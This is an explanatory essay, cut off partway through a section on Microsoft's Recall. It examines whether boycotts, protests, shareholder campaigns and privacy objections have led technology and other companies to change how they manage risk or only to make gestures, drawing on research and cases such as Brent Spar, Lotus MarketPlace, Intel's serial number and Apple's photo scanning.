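# Has public pressure changed how technology companies manage risk?

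## What public pressure is, and how to tell a changed practice from a gesture

Public pressure is action by people outside a company's management, including employees, meant to make the company change by threatening its reputation, revenue, ability to keep staff, legal position or freedom from regulation. Customers boycott, and employees walk out or leak documents. Campaigners press the advertisers and shops a company depends on, take it to court, or ask legislators for new rules. The pressure considered here is aimed at a company's risk management, which is what it does to find, reduce and answer for the harm its products or operations may cause, whether it makes cars, chemicals, software or AI systems.

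A company under public pressure usually responds in some way, but a substantive change and a gesture can look identical when they are announced. A substantive change alters a product, process or rule in a way that changes the risk, and outsiders can check it. A gesture, such as a pledge, donation, committee or cosmetic change, responds to the criticism but leaves the risk much as it was. A company that publicly agrees to all or part of a demand has made a concession, which it may or may not carry out.

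### The direct route and the legal route

In the summer of 2000, the environmental group Greenpeace launched a boycott of Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the upcoming Sydney Olympics. Coke's dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace made a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap and asked people to paste it on Coke machines. Coca-Cola then announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Games.

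The political economist David Baron tells this story in *Going Head to Head* (2003) partly because Greenpeace went straight to the company, when it could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw HFCs in drinks machines, or asked environmental agencies for new regulations. Baron calls this private politics, which his article *Private Politics* (2003) defines as conflict, and the settling of conflict, without relying on lawmaking or the courts. The term covers the contest for public support, the bargaining that follows, and maintaining any deal the two sides reach. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) separates confrontational from cooperative strategies, and McDonald's met both around 1990. One group pressed it to give up its foam sandwich boxes, while another, Environmental Defense, set up a joint task force with the company to study its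 waste.

The other route runs through legislators, regulators and judges. In practice the two routes overlap. *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (LSE USAPP blog, 2018), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad, describes how critics of Nestlé's marketing of infant formula boycotted the company for more than a decade with little success, until regulators in many countries stepped in. In the formal model in their *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and activists gain from being able to apply pressure directly. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to keep it from stepping in, and the possibility of direct pressure benefits the companies and leaves activists worse off.

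### Five steps from words to results

It helps to place a company's response on a scale that runs from talk to outcomes:

1. **Statement.** The company acknowledges a problem or promises to deal with it.
2. **Written policy.** It adopts a rule, target or standard that other people can quote back to it.
3. **Change in organisation or budget.** It hires people, gives someone authority, or moves money.
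4. **Change in product or process.** What it sells, or the way it makes or runs it, is different.
5. **Measured fall in harm.** Someone counts the injuries, emissions or exposures, and the number has dropped.

Coca-Cola's announcement was a statement with a date. New machines without HFCs would be a change in product, and less of the gas in the air would be a reduction in harm. McDonald's changed its product when it replaced the foam box with paper. The task force's 1991 report listed 40 measures to cut solid waste by 80 percent, and the company adopted a written policy by formally agreeing to consider waste when choosing disposable packaging. The 80 percent was a forecast that could be confirmed only by measuring the waste.

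Companies can stall at any point on the scale. Organisation scholars call this "decoupling", and *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes two kinds. The first is a gap between policy and practice, where a company does not do what its rules require, and the second is a gap between means and ends, where it does what it promised but the promise does not serve its purpose. The paper argues that the second kind has become more common and more consequential than the first, and that people usually overlook it.

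In the Brent Spar affair, Shell did nearly everything campaigners asked, but it is doubtful that this reduced any harm. In 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied an old oil storage platform that Shell meant to sink in deep water, and German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Shell gave in, and workers eventually dismantled the platform and used it to build a quay in Norway, so the company certainly changed its process. But according to an article in the journal *Nature*, the environmental effect of sinking the platform would "probably be minimal", and some scientists thought disposal on land was riskier. Greenpeace had estimated that there were 5,000 tons of oil sludge on board, against Shell's estimate of 100, and later apologised for the error. Baron remarks that it can be very hard to know who won when there are no earnings to tabulate.

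A company's statements can still matter, because campaigners can later hold the company to them. In 1997 the oil company BP called for action on climate change and set a goal of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. When it later sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, a Greenpeace campaigner said that BP's green image had given the group a reason to hold it to its "implicit promises". In 2002 BP left the lobby group that was pressing to open the refuge.

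### Three tests

A company can reach the fourth step on the scale for reasons that have nothing to do with the public, so the first question is whether the change would have happened anyway. The cruise line Royal Caribbean once advertised its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. The equipment was real, but only 3 of the company's 26 ships had it, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where state law required it. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, use the case to illustrate their definition of greenwashing, in which a company releases accurate good news about its environmental or social record without fully releasing the bad, and so looks better than it is.

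A second test is therefore needed, which is whether outsiders can check what a company reports. A US government programme let electric utilities report voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases project by project. Lyon and Maxwell note that between 1995 and 2003 the participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme cut theirs. The participants broke no rules, but outsiders needed each company's total emissions to see the rise, and could not get that from a list of successful projects. Scrutiny does seem to affect this kind of selective reporting. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) summarises an international study of companies that publish many minor environmental indicators and omit the important ones, and lists scrutiny from civil society among the key factors that affect how likely companies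 are to do this.

The last test is whether the change survives once public attention has moved on. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reach an emissions target by 2020. About 61 percent met it, 9 percent failed, and the remaining 31 percent stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the outcome. Some of these companies had moved on to more ambitious goals, so dropping a target does not prove bad faith. Still, where the researchers could work out the result from the dropped target and the company's own emissions figures, 63 percent of companies would have missed.

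### When a gesture is the cheaper choice

A toy model can illustrate why a company might choose a gesture over a real change. Its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose campaigners can inflict a loss *L* on a company that ignores them. Doing what they ask costs *C*. A gesture costs *c*, which is much less, but there is a probability *q* that outsiders see through it, and then the company suffers the loss after all. The company has three options:

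- refuse, at a cost of *L*;
- make a gesture, at an expected cost of *c* + *qL*;
- change for real, at a cost of *C*.

It makes a real change only if *C* is less than both *L* and *c* + *qL*. The second condition holds when *q* exceeds (*C* − *c*) / *L*.

If *L* = 100, *C* = 40 and *c* = 5, real change costs the company 40 and refusal costs it 100. That difference doesn't guarantee that the campaign will succeed, because the company can also make a gesture, which costs 5 + 100*q*. If outsiders see through one gesture in ten, the gesture costs 15 and the company makes it. If they see through half, the gesture costs 55 and the company changes its practice instead. The gesture and real change cost the same at *q* = 0.35.

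A larger threatened loss can partly make up for weaker inspection, and vice versa. Doubling the threatened loss to 200 lowers the threshold for *q* to 0.175. If *q* stays at one in ten, campaigners would need to threaten a loss above 350 to get a real change. If the campaign can inflict a loss of only 30, no amount of inspection produces a real change, because compliance costs 40. The company then makes gestures until *q* reaches about 0.83, and refuses beyond that.

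The emissions targets give a rough indication of *q* in practice. The press covered only 3 of the 88 companies that failed, which gives a crude estimate of about 0.03, far below the threshold in the example. All 3 had already admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings after a failure, whereas announcing a target had improved both media sentiment and ratings. In the model's terms, *c* may even be negative, because some gestures bring a company more benefit than they take to make. Shares in two of the three companies in the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did fall by roughly 4 and 6 percent relative to expectation around the time of the articles. Two cases are thin evidence, but they fit the idea that a failure starts to hurt a company when people hear about it. They also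 suggest that companies that admit a failure are the most likely to be penalised for it.

The model leaves out a good deal, including managers' convictions. Some managers would make a change that the arithmetic doesn't justify, or resist one that it does. Baron therefore distinguishes profit, altruism and the threat from activists as motives for responsible conduct, though all three can produce the same behaviour.

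Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts to work best in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch and may not come back. A company's exposure also depends on how its competitors behave. The organisers of a 2001 boycott of Esso petrol held all oil companies responsible for global warming, but targeted Esso because it stood out from firms such as BP.

Another omission is that companies can also stay silent. In Lyon and Maxwell's more elaborate model, where an activist audits what companies disclose, more pressure deters greenwash but also leads some companies to disclose less, which makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

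Companies also learn from past campaigns how to respond to new ones. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, an essay by a campaigner with experience in animal welfare, warns that it is easy to push companies into looking better without being better. Its example is a campaign that attacked AI companies' voluntary safety policies with advertisements quoting their leaders on the risk of catastrophe. The essay argues that companies will be less candid and make less partial progress if they are punished for either. The author would praise companies that take partial steps and punish only those that take none. Commenters were largely sympathetic but had reservations. One replied that the public has every right to know what these leaders believe and to ask why they are building the technology at all.

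Finally, a gesture can reduce support for regulation as well as calm a campaign. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, activists and government officials in the United States about strict environmental rules, then described voluntary measures by industry and asked again. Modest measures were enough to reduce support in all three groups. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when industry did nothing. That fell to 16 percent when every company joined a weak scheme (in one example, packaging with 30 percent recycled content) and to 4 percent when the scheme was demanding (70 percent recycled content). The weak scheme therefore gave companies most of the political benefit of the demanding one. The simple model leaves out this benefit, so it probably understates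 how attractive gestures are.

### Why famous victories prove little

Coca-Cola and Brent Spar are well known because the campaigners got what they asked for. As Baron puts it, "The boycotts we remember are generally the ones that worked." He thinks a complete record would probably show that most fail. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied already differed from the rest, and it affects careful research as well as anecdote. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, drew their sample of boycotts from six national newspapers. They acknowledge that newspapers favour campaigns against prominent companies and that their sample misses unreported boycotts.

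A tally of famous victories overstates how often campaigns succeed, but it may also understate how much the threat of a campaign influences companies. Many companies change early to avoid becoming targets, and lists of campaigns don't include those changes. Baron compares boycotts to the presidential veto. US presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind, so a count of vetoes understates the veto's power.

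Voluntary schemes raise the same problem, because companies choose whether to join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code, and found that members improved no faster than non-members. The companies that joined were also dirtier than others in their line of business, which fits King and Lenox's worry that such a code can be a "smoke screen" for poor performers. Because of that difference, comparing the two groups' pollution in a single year would make the code look harmful whatever its effect, while looking only at the industry's trend would make it look successful, since toxic emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

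The usual remedy is a comparison group. McDonnell and King counted the press releases in which companies advertised their good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and after a boycott began. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. Since all companies might have been issuing more of these releases in those years, the researchers matched the targets with companies of similar size, reputation and past publicity that nobody had boycotted. They concluded that boycotts lead companies to advertise their good works more.

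## Boycotts and protests: how often companies give way

Researchers have tried to look beyond the famous victories by collecting every boycott they could find and counting how many worked, and they usually find that about one in four did. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, draws on several such counts to estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession. That estimate may not hold for less prominent boycotts, and a concession can fall short of what the boycotters demanded.

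### What the one-in-four figure counts

For *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985), Monroe Friedman searched news sources and questioned participants. He identified 90 boycotts, and the practice seemed to be growing more common. Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, later had assistants search five national newspapers from 1990 to 2005 for the word "boycott". They found 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 189 targets in total.

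One of these was the Rainbow Coalition's 2001 boycott of Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set into his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 percent. Anyone could confirm that the advertisement was gone, but a count of concessions doesn't establish whether Toyota carried out its spending plan. Given how many companies quietly dropped their emissions targets, the share of boycotts that led to a completed change is probably below a quarter.

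Newspapers are also an incomplete and sometimes mistaken record of boycotts. King leaves out boycotts that no national paper covered, arguing that they are of less interest because they had little chance of disrupting anything. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it inflates the success rate. If there were as many unreported boycotts as reported ones, and all the unreported ones failed, a success rate of one in four would fall to one in eight. Papers also sometimes report boycotts that didn't happen. For *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, Garrett (1987) took 38 boycotts from press indexes and tried to contact both sides. In three cases, the managers and the supposed boycott leaders told him that there had been no boycott.

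Most of the boycotts in King's collection also had little to do with dangerous products. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent. Environmental concerns made up 11 percent and problems with consumer products 9 percent, so only about a fifth clearly concerned the kind of risk discussed here. Redesigning a product may take years, far longer than pulling an advertisement. The one-in-four figure is therefore a poor guide to how often boycotts change risk management, and if anything it is probably too high.

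### Which companies concede

Press coverage is the best-documented difference between boycotts that succeed and those that fail. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention, especially if the company's reputation had already been falling. This is a correlation, and a shocking grievance might cause both the coverage and the concession. Still, a stronger effect at companies with falling reputations is what one would expect if managers were worried about their company's name.

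Few boycotts get that much attention. In King's 2011 data, the average target drew only 0.6 further articles across the five newspapers in the six months after the boycott was announced, and none drew more than six. Boycotts sponsored by large organisations received follow-up coverage at more than ten times the rate of those run by informal groups, and celebrity support almost quadrupled the rate. Companies in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms got 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. In the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), King advised such companies to concede early, before the coverage built up.

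*Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Eesley and Lenox, 2006) assembled more than 600 cases of pressure from "secondary stakeholders", groups such as activists that have no formal power over a company. It treats the power, legitimacy and urgency of a demand as depending on the combination of group, request and company, so the same group may succeed with one company and fail with another. Research summarised by the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship in *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014) found that companies responded more often to groups with greater financial assets and to requests that the public seemed to consider legitimate. Companies were also more likely to agree when the group had targeted several of them at once. One possible reason is that a company loses less ground to competitors that face the same demand.

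As recently as February 2026, *A CEO-Driven Process Model of Firm Responsiveness to Secondary Stakeholder Demands* described the main drivers of companies' responses as poorly understood and proposed looking at the values and passions of chief executives.

Campaigners also choose their targets, so the success rate is hard to apply to other companies. King compared boycott targets with the 500 largest public companies in the United States and found that boycotters favoured firms with high reputations, firms that others had boycotted before, and industries with a history of boycotts. Adjusting for this barely changed his estimates of share-price losses and press coverage. But campaigners often know things that no database records, such as whether a company's managers are already divided over the issue. If they pick companies that look ready to yield, the success rate of a quarter overstates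 how often a company chosen at random would concede.

### Reputation or lost sales?

Boycotts are meant to reduce a company's sales, but there are good reasons to doubt that most do. Shoppers who ignore a boycott still benefit if it succeeds, and the first few who join are too few for the company to notice. Most boycotts suffer from these two problems, according to Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* Some organisers don't rely on lost sales. McDonnell and King describe the campaign against Heinz's StarKist tuna, which the Earth Island Institute accused of causing the needless killing of dolphins. The institute's director wanted people to associate the slaughter of dolphins with a company that sold itself as healthy and caring, and he didn't claim that the campaign would visibly reduce revenue.

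Researchers usually test for damage with an event study, which compares a company's share price around some piece of news with what the wider market would have predicted. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and then calculate the "abnormal return" for each day:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily drift and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2, and the market rises by 1 percent in a day, the share's expected return is 1.2 percent. If the share falls by 0.3 percent that day, its abnormal return is −1.5 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns for the days around the event gives an estimate of the news's effect on the share price.

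King's 2011 study estimated normal returns from 239 earlier trading days, then measured abnormal returns on the day a boycott was announced and the day after. Shares in the 177 targets fell by an average of 0.46 percent relative to that estimate. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $46 million, enough to make managers pay attention but less than many safety improvements would cost. On each new day of coverage, the share price did worse by about 0.63 percentage points for every article that had already appeared.

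King had earlier applied the method to protests with Sarah Soule, then at Cornell University. They studied 342 protests against public companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. Share prices were about 1 percent lower than expected over the 26 trading days from 20 days before a protest to five days after it. When King and Soule removed cases in which other major news, such as an earnings report or a lawsuit, might have moved the price, the fall shrank to 0.4 percent. This was still statistically significant, but ordinary business news evidently accounted for part of the larger figure.

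A fall in the share price doesn't by itself show that protests work by damaging a company's reputation, because investors may be anticipating lost sales. But the details of the protest study fit the reputational explanation better. Protests did no more damage when they drew larger crowds or came with a boycott. They did more damage when the newspaper stories about them were longer, by about a tenth of a percentage point per paragraph. Companies that the press had covered heavily in the previous year suffered less, perhaps because investors had little left to learn about them.

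In *NGO Activism*, a working paper revised in 2025, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024) found no change in companies' quarterly sales after campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Reputational damage can still harm a company even if its customers stay. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the targeted company's political donations. The company also received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.

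Other evidence suggests that investors also care about a company losing customers or workers, not only about its general image. Share prices fell 5.6 percentage points more after protests about consumer issues than after other protests, and 4 points more after protests about labour. Some boycotts do reduce sales. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* discusses research by Chavis and Leslie on how a government's foreign policy can damage businesses' profits, using the American boycott of French wine during the Iraq war. Shoppers can easily replace a French wine with a Californian one, and Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts to work in that kind of market. However, the winemakers could not meet the boycotters' demand because they did not control French foreign policy.

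The reputational explanation therefore seems right for the typical boycott of a large listed company, with exceptions where customers can easily switch. In either case, the damage may not last. When American unions announced boycotts, the targets' shares fell at first but recovered almost all the loss within 15 trading days. A company that expects a similar recovery can wait. In a 2017 interview with the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King wondered whether frequent campaigns from both political sides were diluting the effect, and suggested that some companies might do better to "wait it out". His boycott data end in 2005, before the advertiser boycott of Facebook in 2020 and the boycott of ChatGPT in 2026, so they can't show whether he is right.

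### Publicity and internal change

If the threat is mainly to a company's reputation, the company can repair it without changing its conduct. Burger King did something like this in 1990, after a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes with sex and violence. It bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

McDonnell and King found that boycotted companies publicise more good works, and the details make this look even more like image repair. The rate of such press releases rose by 12 percent for each additional newspaper article about the boycott, and companies already in the habit of issuing them responded most. But the releases were no more likely than earlier ones to report a donation, and the sums were no larger. One manager similarly told Garrett that his company had started to publicise its efforts on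 the disputed issue, saying, "We never before bragged about or issued press releases."

A company may publicise its charity and also fix the problem, and McDonnell and King didn't test whether more press releases meant fewer concessions. They did find an exception to the general pattern: highly admired companies with a long record of publicising good works were less likely to respond with more such publicity. The researchers explain this by suggesting that these companies felt protected by their reputation.

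The same two researchers later worked with Soule on a study that had more hopeful results. They followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and recorded boycotts, shareholder proposals on social issues, and how each company dealt with the proposals. They also tracked whether companies set up a board committee on social responsibility or began publishing a report on the subject. Companies that activists had targeted were more likely to do so, and those that did became more receptive to later demands. Both measures are changes in organisation, the third of the five steps. Even a committee set up to calm critics can end up with staff and a budget, and give the next campaign someone to talk to.

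How a company responds to pressure may depend on whether activists apply it directly or through government. In *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, Hiatt and colleagues studied climate activism aimed at US oil and gas companies. Pressure through government led the companies to adopt new internal practices, while direct pressure led them to change how they presented themselves to the outside world. Each kind of pressure also seemed to weaken the companies' response to the other.

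That result is discouraging for campaigners who hope to combine the two, but other evidence conflicts with it. In activist organisations' campaigns against US companies in the 1990s and early 2000s, widespread protest worked against highly visible companies when it came with supportive government action or intense media scrutiny. Oil companies may be unusual because few of them could satisfy climate activists without shrinking their main business, so they are especially tempted to respond by working on their image.

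### Campaigns around shareholder meetings

Shareholders can apply pressure more formally, by putting proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. NGOs often time their campaigns to coincide with the meeting. Fioretti and colleagues examined 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 companies and found that 24 percent took place on the day of the meeting.

NGOs gain publicity from campaigning on the day of a company's shareholder meeting. When the campaign was one of an NGO's first three, Google searches for the NGO's name rose by almost 50 percent over the next three months. The campaigns had no detectable effect on that year's votes, largely because shareholders vote in advance. Microsoft's shareholders, for instance, had cast more than 85 percent of the eligible votes before the company's 2023 meeting. The campaigns didn't improve companies' environmental and social ratings either,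 but they raised the chance of a related shareholder proposal at the next meeting by 12 percentage points.

Earlier campaigns achieved more:

| Timing of the campaign | What followed |
|---|---|
| Six months before the meeting | Related proposals succeeded more often, by 2 percentage points, with no rise in votes |
| Three to four months before | Environmental and social ratings rose by about 3 percent over the next year |
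| One month before | Related proposals succeeded more often, by 3 percentage points, and won nearly 2 points more of the vote |

The way Fioretti and colleagues define success helps explain the six-month result. A proposal succeeds if it wins a majority, or if the shareholder withdraws it before the vote, which usually means that the company has promised something in return. An early campaign leaves time for such a deal. By this definition, about a third of the 4,483 environmental and social proposals in their data succeeded. As with boycotts, the weakness is that a withdrawn proposal counts as a success before the company has done anything.

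Ratings are a weak check on whether companies do what they promised. Fioretti and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are limited as measures of social and environmental impact. An overall score can also mix real changes with symbolic ones. Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026) try to avoid this in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure* by separating substantive, symbolic and compliance-oriented conduct in data on 785 company-years.

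The gains from earlier campaigns are small, but meeting-day campaigns may contribute to them indirectly. NGOs that had campaigned on meeting days were more successful when they later backed a proposal, though each additional meeting-day campaign helped less than the one before. The study's proposed explanation is that an NGO first earns a reputation for toughness and then uses it in negotiations. If so, an unsuccessful campaign may still make the next one more effective.

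*The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (2025) links NGO campaigns to more forced departures of chief executives, lower executive pay, more shareholder resolutions and more votes against management. Badly run companies may simply attract more campaigns, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the paper uses two influences on campaigning that individual companies don't control: natural disasters and the spread across US states of laws that protect critics from lawsuits meant to silence them. The results suggest that managers have personal reasons to take campaigns seriously even when the share price barely moves, although losing a chief executive doesn't make a company's products safer.

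Some of the best evidence that pressure can bring a measured fall in harm comes from studying investors. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* uses data from individual plants and finds that companies targeted by environmentally minded shareholders cut their toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions and cancer-causing pollution. Air quality improved within a mile of the plants. The companies spent more on equipment and projects to reduce pollution, at some cost to their financial performance. Lower production didn't explain the cuts, and the researchers also ruled out biased reporting. However, these activists owned shares in the companies they were pressing. Campaigners without shares have to persuade people who hold them, which is difficult when a founder controls most of the votes or the company isn't publicly traded.

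## Privacy: when users' objections stopped or altered a product

Privacy campaigns have produced some of the clearest cases of companies giving up products because people objected. Lotus cancelled a consumer database in 1991, Intel dropped an identifying number from its chips in 2000, Facebook closed an advertising programme in 2009, and Apple abandoned a plan to scan photos in 2022. In 2024 Microsoft redesigned a feature that kept a running record of a user's screen. Like other famous victories, these cases can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed, but they help explain which products companies drop or change.

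One explanation is that most of these products were separate features, new or not yet on sale, so the company could drop them without losing much income. Real change was therefore cheap in the terms of the cost model. If that is right, the same anger should achieve much less against data collection that earns a company's revenue. Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 is the hard test of this explanation, because the anger was intense and most of the company's money came from advertising targeted with users' data.

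### Lotus MarketPlace: Households (1990–91)

In 1990 Lotus, which made the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, was preparing to sell a CD-ROM database of 120 million American consumers, with data from the credit bureau Equifax. It was priced at $695, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991). The database would have let a small business pick an area, age range, income bracket and marital status, and print mailing labels for everyone who matched. Lotus had left out telephone numbers, actual incomes, credit data and purchase histories, and it offered to delete anyone who asked.

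By January 1991 more than 30,000 people had asked Lotus to remove their names from MarketPlace: Households, its planned consumer database on disc. Some customers also threatened to stop buying Lotus's spreadsheet, 1-2-3, the technology writer Simson Garfinkel reported at the time in *New Privacy Threats*. Privacy advocates warned that burglars could use the discs to find wealthy women over 80 who lived alone.

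Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product that month, about two months before it was due to ship. In the press release, Lotus (1991) maintained that the product protected privacy and blamed the cancellation on an "emotional firestorm" and the unexpected cost of dealing with people's concerns. Its chief executive, Jim Manzi, said that the database was "not part of our core business" and that a long fight over privacy would be bad for Lotus. Lotus also stopped shipping a companion database of seven million businesses, which had been on sale since October.

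MarketPlace never came back, but the trade in personal data continued. Garfinkel pointed out that businesses could already buy all the information on the discs elsewhere. He thought the only significant difference was that MarketPlace had received wide publicity.

Equifax at first went further than the protesters had asked. It had hired one of its most prominent critics, the Columbia University professor Alan Westin, as a privacy consultant. Garfinkel reports in *Separating Equifax from Fiction* that, on Westin's advice, the company closed a target-marketing unit worth $12 million a year that summer. The closure was a real sacrifice, but a small one for a company with revenue of $1.5 billion by 1994. Its competitor Trans Union kept its target-marketing business and fought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, which eventually barred it from selling marketing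 lists drawn from credit files (FTC 2000).

Equifax later returned to marketing with data from other sources. American Banker's *Beyond Credit Ratings* reported that it agreed to pay $260 million for the consumer information division of R. L. Polk, which held demographic and lifestyle data. Equifax then bought Naviant, which had a list of 100 million e-mail addresses, for about $135 million. By 2007 it was offering to add more than 700 demographic details to its clients' customer records. The company said it kept this business separate from its credit files, so the limit on using credit data may have held. But people had been alarmed in 1991 that a business could buy a list of them sorted by age, family and income, and Equifax was now selling such lists on a larger scale.

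### Intel's Pentium III serial number (1999–2000)

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique number that software could read. The company said this would make online purchases more secure and help IT departments keep track of their computers. Privacy groups thought websites would use the number to follow people around the internet.

On 25 January three of those groups, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Privacy International, announced a boycott. Under Intel's original plan, users could switch the number off, but it would come back on whenever the computer restarted. Intel promised the same day that the number would stay off until the user turned it on, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). The groups continued their boycott. Three days later the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Intel's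 chief executive that the feature threatened anonymity online "whether the default is on or off", according to the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999).

The dispute had been about how much privacy people should give up for security, until technical experts argued that the processor number would not provide that security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) explained in *Intel's Processor ID* that a website asking for the number would have to accept whatever the software on the user's machine sent back. A criminal could easily make that software send a false number, so only honest users would lose their privacy.

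In March a Canadian company, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), published a small program that could read the serial number even when Intel's control utility showed it as switched off. The company sold privacy software and stood to gain from the publicity, but anyone with a Pentium III could run the program and check. Intel's main concession had been to let users keep the number switched off, and the program showed that this control was unreliable.

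Intel then agreed to work with computer makers to disable the processor serial number in the factory, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). It is unclear how many makers did so. An NEC computer manual said that the "vast majority" of Pentium III systems shipped with the number enabled (under the heading *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*).

The lasting change came with Intel's next chip, code-named Willamette. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (April 2000), Declan McCullagh reported that a management committee had dropped the serial number after hearing objections from marketing, privacy and engineering staff. His unnamed source at Intel said the gains were not enough "to overcome the bad rep it would give us". But an Intel spokesman denied to The Register that pressure from privacy groups had killed the number, and another said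 that security companies had not taken it up (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

Both accounts are probably true. Intel wanted to avoid a bad reputation and had very little to lose by dropping the serial number. If software companies had built products around it, the committee might have decided differently. Still, The Register pointed out that the alternatives Intel recommended, such as smartcards and digital certificates, had existed before the serial number, so they don't explain the change of mind. Willamette went on sale as the Pentium 4 without a serial number, and Intel did not bring it back in later PC processors.

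### Apple's plan to scan photos (2021–22)

In August 2021 Apple announced software, intended as a safety measure, that would search the photos people uploaded to its iCloud storage service for known child sexual abuse material. Human reviewers would check what the software flagged before Apple reported anyone.

Privacy advocates, security researchers, digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and some of Apple's own employees objected. Apple offered to have an independent auditor oversee the system, but the protests continued. In early September, Apple postponed the launch, citing feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others", as Fortune (2021) reported.

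Researchers added two arguments to the discomfort over phones inspecting their owners' pictures. They said that nothing in the system would prevent its later use against other kinds of content, and that it might not work. The Free Speech Project's *Release of proposed Apple surveillance software to fight child sexual abuse delayed* (2021) describes a test at Imperial College London in which researchers altered images in ways a viewer would not notice. The altered images escaped detection 99.9 percent of the time.

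Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. It began letting users encrypt their iCloud photos, as Cult of Mac reported, and focused on Communication Safety, a feature that parents can turn on for children's devices. The encryption makes the decision harder to reverse, because Apple cannot inspect photos on its servers when only the user holds the key.

Apple was still standing by its decision in September 2023, when it explained its reasons in more detail. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, said that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to "bulk surveillance", according to the IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). He also expected it to create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems. Critics had made much the same case two years earlier. They may have persuaded Apple, or Apple may have used their arguments to justify a retreat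 it had already decided on. Either way, Apple would find it embarrassing to bring scanning back after publicly calling it a danger.

Apple gave that explanation because Heat Initiative, a child-safety organisation, had told the company it would campaign against the withdrawal and for tools to detect abuse images, as AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* describes. Silicon UK's *Apple Abandons Plan To Check iOS Devices For Child Abuse Images* notes that many child-safety and security experts had praised the original plan.

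Their objection is serious. The people most likely to benefit from scanning were the children in the pictures, who lacked the influence that Apple's customers had. The Imperial College result somewhat weakens the case for scanning, but many offenders would never bother to disguise their files. Apple never ran the system, so nobody has measured how much abuse it would have uncovered or how many innocent people it would have exposed. The withdrawal was a substantive change, but whether it lowered the total risk depends on how one weighs those two unknowns.

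The earlier victories also had drawbacks, though smaller ones. Manzi argued that MarketPlace would have given small firms a marketing tool that only larger ones could afford. Schneier thought Intel's number had one good use, tracing stolen processors, at a time when hijackers sometimes killed truck drivers for their cargo, but Intel had already ruled that use out. Pressure from users moves a company towards what those users want, which may not be the safer option. The later campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model available raises the same problem.

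### Microsoft's Recall (2024–25)

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall would take a snapshot of the screen every five seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft stressed that the snapshots would never leave the computer.

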